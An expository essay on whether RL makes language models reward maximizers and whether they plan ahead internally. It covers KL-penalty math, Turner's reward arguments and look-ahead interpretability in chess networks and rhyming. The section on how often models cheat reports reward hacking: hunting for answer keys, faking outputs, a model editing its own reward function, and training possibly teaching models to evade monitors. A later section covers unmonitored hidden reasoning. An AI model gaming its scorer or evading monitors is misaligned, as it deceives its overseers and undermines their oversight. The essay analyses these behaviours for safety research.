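Suppose a model can respond to a programming task in three ways. With probability 0.70 it writes an ordinary answer that doesn't work, for a reward of 0. With probability 0.29 it writes a good answer, for a reward of 1. With probability 0.01 it writes a cheat that exploits a flaw in the scorer, for a reward of 2. The average reward is 0.31. If the model writes the good answer, its reward is 0.69 above average, and one update with an unrealistically large step size of $\alpha = 1$ raises that answer's probability from 29% to about 52%. The ordinary answer's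 probability falls to about 47%, and the cheat's rises from 1% to 1.1%.

The cheat has the highest reward of the three options, but this step hardly changes its probability because the model didn't write it. A chess engine would have scored all three options and chosen the cheat immediately. If the model writes eight answers to each task, the cheat appears in about 8% of batches, and training can reinforce it only in those batches. A cheat with a starting probability of one in a million would appear about once in 125,000 tasks.

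### Turner's account of reward

In 2022 Turner argued that many people, including RL researchers, had misunderstood what this rule does. He argued that reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the system was doing, and that the system need not represent reward, let alone seek it.

He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The computations running when the button is pressed are mostly about trash and cans, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button changes its habits, and it could then press the button itself. But nothing it has learned so far aims at button presses, and pressing the button might make it less inclined to put trash away.

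Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not produce systems that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always went along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as getting reward. Some RL algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to end up with the reward-maximizing policy, but the guarantees assume very thorough exploration. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and Turner points out that a person who learned this way would have to travel across the world to try cocaine if it were rewarding enough.

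To make the question testable, he calls a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward. A person who would rather have the pleasure of pizza than the pizza itself is a reward optimizer when it comes to pizza. The definition is based on what a system chooses, so a system could meet it without running any search.

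Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Several commenters thought this left out the systems most worth worrying about. In model-based RL, a system uses a model to predict what its actions would lead to and compares them by the reward they would bring. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. One commenter argued that this search does aim at reward. If it runs for long enough, it reaches finished games, which it scores by the actual win or loss, so errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the result. On this view, the network is only a cache of results that the search would otherwise have to work out again. The commenter also noted that such programs will give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because they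 are rewarded for winning, whatever the margin.

Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's optimizing doesn't come from searching on the reward. Much of it comes from a network that may have learned to value things that were associated with winning in past games, such as captured pieces. The commenter is right about what would happen with unlimited search, but AlphaZero has limited time per move, so Turner is right about the actual program. Even a perfect search wouldn't change the record of who won, though, because the reward is a number attached to finished games inside AlphaZero's model of Go, and no move in that model can alter the record.

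Another commenter observed that people are model-based learners at least sometimes, particularly when a decision is important, and expected any highly capable AI to be one too. This objection seriously limits Turner's argument as a forecast. The argument holds up better as a description of language models, since nearly all developers train them with policy-gradient methods and no built-in search. That doesn't settle whether such a model learns to look ahead by itself.

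By 2025 Turner had withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system early in training would have learned nothing about reward, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and AIs that seek reward before RL begins. If it writes in its reasoning that the grader probably checks only the last line, and then gets a high score, the update strengthens that reasoning along with the answer. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect RL to produce it spontaneously.

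### Whether RL is a kind of imitation

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope make the broader claim that training shapes virtually all AIs, including those trained by RL, to mimic some distribution of data.

The policy-gradient rule gives some support to the view that training on rewards resembles imitation. When a model learns from human text, each update moves the parameters along $\nabla\log p_\theta(y)$, where $y$ is the human-written text. The policy-gradient rule multiplies the same factor by $r(y)-b$, the reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is 0 and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the rule trains the model to imitate its own passing answers. With an ordinary baseline, it also pushes the model away from answers that score below average, which Belrose and Pope call negative imitation.

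RL does resemble imitation, but the resemblance is less reassuring than it sounds. A model imitates human writers in pretraining, but in RL it imitates its own most successful attempts, which change as the model changes and can include behaviour no person has ever shown. After enough rounds, the scorer may have had more influence on what the model imitates than any human writer. Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitators depends on the model copying people, who don't take over the world, so it doesn't carry over to a model that copies its own successful attempts.

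### From a nudge to an argmax

Developers can limit this drift by subtracting a penalty for leaving the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when nothing has changed. If $p_0$ is the starting model and $p$ the new one, training then tries to maximize

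$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a given amount of drift costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model has a simple form:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to get $r(y)=\beta\log\bigl(Z\,p^*(y)/p_0(y)\bigr)$ and put that into the objective. The terms in $p_0$ cancel, leaving

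$$\beta\log Z\;-\;\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So the objective is highest when $p = p^*$.

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, the standard way of revising a belief in the light of evidence. The starting model is the belief held beforehand, and the reward acts as the evidence. With the three answers from the programming task, the optimum looks like this:

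| Penalty $\beta$ | Ordinary answer (reward 0) | Good answer (reward 1) | Cheat (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 34% | 64% |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At $\beta = 1$, training has nudged the model towards better answers, and it still rarely cheats. At $\beta = 0.1$, it cheats almost every time. The same formula covers both cases. As $\beta$ decreases, the model goes from mostly reproducing patterns in its data, as the critics describe, towards an argmax, which produces whatever scores highest.

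A low starting probability gives little protection against a cheat that earns more reward. To match the probability of an answer that starts out $N$ times as likely, another answer needs an extra reward of $\beta\ln N$. The good answer starts out 29 times as likely as the cheat, so the two become equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a cheat that started out a million times less likely than the good answer would need only 1.4 extra points of reward to match it.

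An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. But language models normally give every word at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros are rare in practice. The formula describes where perfect training would end up, whereas real training can reinforce only the answers the model samples. Rare answers therefore stay rare mainly because the model never writes them during training.

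Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the single best answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite signs of it in translation, summarization and other tasks, where reward training made text less fluent and more repetitive. They think collapse would be a flaw even if the reward measured perfectly what people want, and conclude that the method works because it keeps the model close to its starting point, not because it maximizes reward. That seems right for a penalty large enough to matter, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the model in the example cheats despite the penalty.

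None of this determines what the model computes when it runs. A model trained to the bottom row of the table produces the highest-scoring answer almost every time, but it needn't compare any answers to do so, because the comparing happened during training. It would give the same answers as an argmax searcher on tasks like those in its training, without being an optimizer in the 2019 sense. The formula doesn't show what the model would do on a very different task, since it covers only answers that training scored.

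### How much of the penalty remains

Published recipes for training reasoning models often drop the penalty. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six RL algorithms without it, following two earlier recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero, because it could constrain the model's learning. They also tried a penalty of 0.001, which made little difference to how often the model was right on a single attempt. But when the model had 128 attempts at each problem, it solved far fewer problems with the penalty than without it.

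By the formula, a penalty that small hardly restrains the model. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ for a right answer is $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$. The optimal model therefore answers correctly practically every time on any problem the starting model has a realistic chance of solving.

When the reward is only pass or fail, however, all passing answers get the same reward, and the formula keeps them in their original proportions. With an almost negligible penalty, the trained model would therefore answer as the starting model does, with the failures removed, rather than settle on one perfect answer. In practice, training still tends to reduce the variety of answers.

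Other factors also keep a model close to its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping training early acts as an implicit penalty on drift, and that adding an explicit penalty often changes little by comparison. It cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found that, for the same amount of drift, an explicit penalty increased the measured reward but not what the reward was supposed to measure. PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, also limits how far the model can move in one step, though many small steps can still add up to a large change.

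These methods come from openly published research, and the leading companies publish little about the equivalent settings for their own models. When a method drops the penalty for drifting from the original model, the model keeps its original character mainly because training is limited in length and uses the model's own outputs. How much RL has changed these models therefore has to be measured.

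### What RL adds to a pretrained model

Yue and colleagues made the most direct measurements. They compared models before and after RL training on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the starting models in mathematics were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and had received only pretraining. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

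The RL-trained models did better than their starting models on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version. In another experiment, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share the model could solve in 256 attempts.

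A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a starting model has a 5% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. With 128 attempts per problem, it solves about 99.9% of them. Suppose RL then raises its chance to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The model now solves 45% of problems on one attempt, but no more than 50% with any number of attempts. For a user who wants one answer, it is much better than before, even though it can solve fewer problems.

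A model that guesses often enough will eventually guess right, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had solved 25 very hard questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The starting model also gave high probabilities to the solutions its RL-trained version wrote. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without teaching them new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model could solve problems that its starting model could not.

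Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reached a similar conclusion without training anything. They changed only how the software draws text from a pretrained model. Their method favours more probable answers by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the software approximates this by writing a stretch of text, rewriting it from a random point onward, and keeping or rejecting the new version according to how probable it is.

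On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with the new method, and 78.5% after RL on similar problems. On programming problems, the new method scored 57.3% and the RL-trained model scored 53.7%. The new method needed nearly nine times as much text per answer.

The penalty formula also covers this method. If the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its starting probability, then $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is $p_0(y)$ raised to the power $1+1/\beta$, and $\beta = 1/3$ gives the fourth power. So most of RL's gain in mathematics could be obtained with a "reward" that contained no information about which answers were right. The differences may also be local, since Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that this kind of sharpening departs from ordinary sampling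 mainly at a small number of points where the model's next step is uncertain.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step in each reasoning model, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a pattern of internal activity that made the pretrained model take that kind of step when added to it. They then built a hybrid in which the pretrained model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined which kind of step to trigger and when. For models trained purely by RL, the hybrid recovered on average about 76% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the reasoning model, while intervening on only 5 to 12% of the words. For models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning, it recovered about 11%.

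Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform. The hybrid uses the reasoning model at every word, so the RL-trained network still contributes a great deal. The choice of when to use each step also matters, as in a chess engine, whose strength comes from the order in which it carries out very simple operations. If RL teaches a model when to set a subgoal and when to give up on an approach, it could make the model much more goal-directed without adding any new kind of step.

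All three results fit Byrnes's view that pretraining supplies most of what language models can do. But *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) cites a study whose title states an opposing view, that RL teaches language models new skills by combining ones they already have. Combining old skills could give a model what is in practice a new ability, even if no single step is new. For example, suppose a problem takes six steps and the pretrained model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in a million attempts, so even 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail. If RL on shorter problems first raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 53% of the time.

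Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL, or RL on tasks where the model acts and sees the results, would give a model abilities beyond those of the starting model. The models they tested were small by current standards, unlike the systems that produced the mathematics of 2026. The studies are good evidence that the RL of 2025 mostly sharpened abilities the starting model already had. The argmax end of the scale is also closer than it might seem, because sharpening moves a model toward it, and a model can start cheating without gaining any new ability.

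### How often models cheat

Many real cases resemble the cheat in the programming example. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that models look for hidden answer keys and copy competitors' work, and that one agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models across 25 scenarios where cheating is possible. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

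Cheating rates are higher on another benchmark, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate at 11%, the next best model cheats 39% of the time, and Grok cheats 78% of the time. The two tests roughly agree on which models are worst, but the rates clearly depend on the tasks and on how cheating is counted. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. It did not prompt any model to cheat.

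Modern language models generally go through RL, so cheating rates that range from under 1% to over 60% suggest that RL does not by itself determine how much a model cheats. The details of the training matter, and the penalty formula suggests one reason why. Suppose a test gives a reward of 1 to honest solutions and cheats alike. Passing answers keep their original proportions at the optimum, so a model that starts with a 29% chance of an honest solution and a 1% chance of a cheat will end up cheating about one time in thirty. If the task is harder and the chance of an honest solution starts at 0.01%, with the cheat still at 1%, the model will end up cheating 99% of the time. A developer who trains a model on tasks it can't yet do, using tests it can fool, should therefore expect the model to cheat.

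A low cheating rate is harder to interpret. It may mean that the developer closed the loopholes or trained the model specifically not to exploit them. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training might also be teaching models to evade the monitors. The policy-gradient rule would do this even if the model had no desire to deceive, because when a monitor catches some cheats and withholds their reward, training reinforces the ones it missed.

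### Reward or habit

Turner argues that these rates don't prove him wrong or show that the models want reward, because "reward hacking" covers two different things. In one, which he calls specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution, for instance by writing the expected test results into its program. In the other, the system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that calculates it. He thinks almost all the reward hacking observed in language models is specification gaming. A model could write the test results into its program because that has worked before, just as the robot puts trash in a can.

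A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether the model is seeking reward. If it writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X," it may be seeking reward, but it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think.

A model can cheat at a task even when nobody has trained it to cheat at that task. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) had GPT-4 revise its own tweets over several rounds to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, and telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic tweets did not prevent this. The model's parameters never changed, so feedback and a stated aim were enough to produce the effect. When an agent with a goal in its prompt takes a harmful shortcut, the cause may therefore be the prompt and the feedback rather than a lasting desire instilled by RL.

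Pan also trained agents by RL to play text adventures, where reward clearly did affect behavior. Agents trained to maximize points were less moral and more inclined to seek power than agents that chose actions at random. But harmful acts often earned points, so an agent that habitually repeated whatever had scored before would behave the same way as one that was trying to earn points.

An experiment can separate the two explanations only if pursuing reward and following habit would lead to different behaviour, as they did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. An Anthropic experiment came close to this for language models. The researchers put Claude through a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse behaviour, until it could edit its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong general desire for reward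 in that model, but weaker evidence about later models, which have had more RL.

Another test would be to convince a model that nobody is scoring its work and see whether it still cheats. Models cheat on benchmarks even after training has ended, when a high score no longer brings any reward. This could be habit, or the model may be unable to tell a benchmark from training. Habit would be the better explanation if the model cheated at the same rate when it believed nobody was scoring it. If it stopped, it would at least be responding to the prospect of a score. Plain instructions provide a rougher version of this test. Mazeika says that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. One would not expect this of a system that cared only about its score, unless it thought the scorer was also checking for obedience.

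Whether training on rewards makes a language model a maximizer matters more for predicting what the next agent will do than for dealing with harm an agent has already done. A habit of fooling tests should show up mainly during tests, but a system that pursued reward itself would have a reason to target the scorer, and anyone who controlled the scorer, in situations that looked nothing like its training.

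Turner has said he would change his mind if ordinary RL, with no instruction to maximize reward and no examples of doing so, produced a system that met two conditions. Across many kinds of task, it would have to choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward more than 70% of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. He adds a second, harder test, which requires the same result in a model that had never read about AI. A model that passed only the first test might have become a reward optimizer by imitation, because its training data so often described clever AIs that way.

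## Whether a language model looks ahead before it writes

Developers don't build a search into a language model, but training could still produce one, which would make the network a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The search would have to happen after the network reads the text so far and before it gives probabilities for the next word. In between, the text passes through a fixed series of stages called layers. Each layer updates the network's activations, a long list of numbers for each word.

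Suppose the next word is a chess move. The network could arrive at it in three quite different ways:

- With a *stored response*, it recognizes a familiar kind of position and gives the move that usually goes with it. For example, it might have learned what a knight attacking two pieces at once looks like, and that such attacks are usually good.
- With *look-ahead*, it represents a later step in advance, such as a checkmate two moves away, and that representation affects the move it gives now.
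- With *comparison*, it works out several futures, scores each one, and gives the move that leads to the best.

A chess engine looks ahead by comparing possible moves, but look-ahead can also involve a single forecast, as when a missile predicts where its target will be. Both methods can produce the same move, so researchers can learn little from good play about which one a network uses, and they have to look inside the network. Chess is the clearest place to start because it has right answers and the process of searching for them is well understood.

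### Grandmaster chess without a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a network could replace. They took 10 million games people had played on the chess website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken more than 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to predict each estimate from the position and the move alone.

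To play, ordinary software asks the network about every legal move (there are usually about 30) and picks the one with the highest prediction:

$$\hat a(s)=\arg\max_{a}\ \hat Q(s,a).$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the predicted chance of winning after move $a$ in position $s$. The software takes an argmax over moves but never plays out the opponent's replies, so the network has to give a tempting but bad move a low $\hat Q$ straight away.

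The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for Stockfish. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the model's training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

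The program had trouble in winning positions. The training data recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took, so the network rated many winning moves about equally and the program picked among them more or less at random. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five, and it could not ensure that it would follow that line on its next turn. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all looked like near-certain wins. MIRI's description of an engine that always plays to win doesn't fit this program very well, even though the program could beat almost any human player.

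A very refined kind of stored response would explain these results. Look-ahead might too, since Ruoss and colleagues measured how well the network played, not how it worked inside. Among smaller networks with the same number of parameters, one with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and one with 8 layers solved 79.5%, though 4 layers did worse than 2 and there was no gain beyond 16. This is a hint of look-ahead, which would need the extra sequential steps that more layers allow, but plenty of other computations would need them too.

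Stockfish searched extensively to produce the training data, and searching during play still helps. In the same tournament, the engine Leela Chess Zero rated 2292 when it played the move its network ranked highest and 2858 when it also ran a search. By the usual rating formula, the searching version would take about 96% of the points in a match between the two.

### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, including Russell (2024), studied the network from the chess engine Leela with the search removed. The network processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes words, so the researchers could examine what it stored on each square. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because a simple rule of thumb was unlikely to solve these.

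In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, what it stores on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a slightly altered version of each position, for instance by removing one piece, so that the best move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activations on one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. If this makes the correct move much less likely, Leela was relying on information stored there.

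The researchers measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a move with probability $p$. Patching the destination of White's second move, at the tenth layer, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% to about 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, where the researchers expected large effects, patching even the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to about 37%.

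They also found part of the route the information took. Transformers contain components called attention heads, which copy information from one square (or one word) to another. One head often carried information from the destination of White's second move back to the destination of the first. Each head has a table of numbers that set how much each square draws on each other square. Setting one of this head's numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the whole network, cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

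Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's activations, to predict where White's second move would go. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The probe alone would show only that the information was present, but together with the patching results it is strong evidence for look-ahead, at least in difficult positions like the ones they selected. They didn't test other kinds of positions for comparison.

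In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended earlier tests of look-ahead in the chess network Leela to White's third and fourth moves. Leela represented these too, though the fourth only faintly. Cruz then took 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. When he disrupted the square for White's second move in one line, Leela often became more likely to start the other line.

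An engine that compared the two lines would behave like this, but so could one that didn't, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that weakens one must strengthen the other. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that Leela looks ahead along two lines than that it scores one against the other. Cruz says he can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing a sophisticated kind of pattern matching. The head that carries information backwards seemed to respond to particular arrangements of squares, wherever they came in the sequence of moves.

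Leela's network has only 15 layers, so it can't work through thousands of lines one after another as Stockfish does. Any comparison would have to happen in parallel. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something like this in a newer version of Leela. They broke its activity down into features, which are patterns with a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". They then listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's two top-ranked moves. The two lists shared only about 7% of their features, so the network evaluates the two moves largely separately.

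This is the closest anyone has come to finding comparison in these networks, but the cases need not be about the future. In a position where White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, the network gave that move only 29% and a pawn capture 36%. Its output did depend on relevant facts, since the queen move fell to 9% when the researchers made the network register the target square as defended by a rook. But the queen move rose to 92% when they removed one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate. An engine that tried each legal move and checked the result would find the checkmate with or without the pawn.

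### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Even when Leela looks ahead correctly, it doesn't always play the move it found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but chose a different move in its final output. In nearly half of these puzzles, the winning move led to forced checkmate.

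Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles, and the look-ahead seemed to work normally. The later layers overrode it because they favoured safe play, and 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously failed.

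Leela has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move Leela chose. If the network had compared the two estimates, it would nearly always have played the winning move, so this is good evidence that it didn't compare them in these puzzles. The full engine, which runs a search, finds the winning moves if it searches for long enough.

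For arguments about mesa-optimizers, this means that researchers can't predict what a network will do just by finding a planning mechanism in it. They also need to know what else influences the output, because a habit learned from ordinary games can outweigh a correct calculation. Such a network is a poor match for the usual example of an optimizer, a chess engine, which doesn't pass up a win it has found.

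Leela's developers trained it to predict the results of a search, in a game with a single objective, and its every output is a legal move. A language model instead learns from text by people who mostly weren't searching systematically for anything. Jenner and colleagues therefore present their result as proof that a transformer can learn to look ahead, and say it doesn't allow immediate conclusions about language models. Ruoss and colleagues tested one language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, on their puzzles, and it solved 66.5%. That is impressive for a system trained on text, but any of the three mechanisms could explain it.

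### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Researchers often use rhyme to look for planning in language models, because ending a line on a particular word takes preparation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could improvise the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" at the start and write a line that leads to it.

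In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, wrote a rhyming couplet. They found that the model represented two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", before it wrote the second line. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line. Because the representation affected the output, this is a clear case of look-ahead.

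Since Haiku had two endings in mind, so to speak, it is tempting to say that it was comparing them. But a good predictor may need to represent several endings without choosing among them. Suppose that people who wrote the first line would end the second with "rabbit" 60% of the time and "habit" 40% of the time. Suppose also that the second line begins with "His hungry" in 30% of the "rabbit" versions and 5% of the "habit" versions. An accurate model should then give that opening a probability of

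$$0.6\times 0.3+0.4\times 0.05=0.20.$$

The model can get this number by representing both endings and weighting them by how likely they are, without comparing how good a poem each would make. If the software draws "His hungry", the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.18/0.20, or 90%. The choice came from a random draw, although from outside the model looks as if it has picked a plan and is carrying it out. An argmax searcher would have scored the endings and written towards the best one.

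Later studies looked for planning in many more models. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of the final word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between so that the final word fits. The study reports evidence of such planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on rhymes and question answering.

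The words before a rhyme provide a stricter test of look-ahead than the rhyme itself, because a model that only improvises could change its last word and leave the rest of the line alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers steered a model's rhyme features, artificially changing the activity that represents the rhyme, and checked how soon the new line departed from the original. Lines also vary when the software draws words at random, so the researchers used that variation as a baseline. Steering changed the line more than random drawing did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. This supports look-ahead in the larger models and suggests that the smaller ones mostly improvise.

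*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the most reason to doubt that language models look ahead. Ma and Rui tested three families of models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they used activation patching to test whether the models relied on that information, only Gemma-3-27B did. In that model, the influence moved from the rhyme word in the first line to the line break at around the thirtieth layer, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word in the first line, and patching the line break had almost no effect on them.

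The first line already ends in "grab it", so a network may encode the sound of the rhyme without using it. A probe can therefore find the rhyme in models that don't plan with it, which is a good reason to distrust any claim about planning that rests on probes alone.

Ma and Rui's results are harder to reconcile with those for the 23 models in *What's the plan?*. Part of the explanation may be that the experiments test different things. Steering adds a signal from outside and shows that a model can respond to a planned ending, but not that the model had planned one itself. Patching disturbs what the model stored by itself, which shows whether the model was relying on it. Ma and Rui's negative finding also concerns the line break, so it doesn't rule out plans that form elsewhere in the line.

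These experiments suggest that some language models look ahead and that larger models do so more often, or at least more strongly, but that look-ahead is far from universal even over a single line of verse. None of the experiments found a model scoring several possible continuations and choosing the best. They mostly didn't look for this, so the result is weaker evidence against it than a failed search would be. The prompt also set the target in each case, because the first line determines what the second must rhyme with. Belrose and Pope could accept all of this, since a model that plans towards a rhyme set by the prompt hasn't acquired an aim of its own.

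### Solving hard problems without writing anything down

Rhyming takes little thought, and the models in these studies are small by current standards. Larger models can now do much harder things without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. One of these is that models used to need written reasoning to solve hard problems.

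AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model could solve would take the student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

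Astra is unlikely to have solved 40-minute problems by recalling stored responses, unless it had seen very similar ones. It must be computing intermediate results somewhere in its activations. But working through a calculation is different from representing a future step before reaching it, and different again from trying several approaches and keeping the most promising. A student who multiplies two large numbers mentally takes many steps without considering alternatives. Astra may well do something closer to comparing approaches on the hardest problems, since people usually have to try more than one idea on them, but its score can't show whether it does.

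The ability seems to come at least partly from pretraining. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that reasoning without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. That fits Yudkowsky's point about the factors of 10,403, since human text contains many answers printed without any working.

This finding counts against one version of the critics' case. If predicting text is enough to teach a network to carry out long calculations, then the fact that it was trained only to predict is no reason to think that little goes on inside it. The finding has less bearing on the critics' claim about goals, since a network can use a calculation to answer whatever question is in the prompt. But if a network did learn to score possible futures and compare them, it could presumably learn that from prediction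 too, without being rewarded for it.

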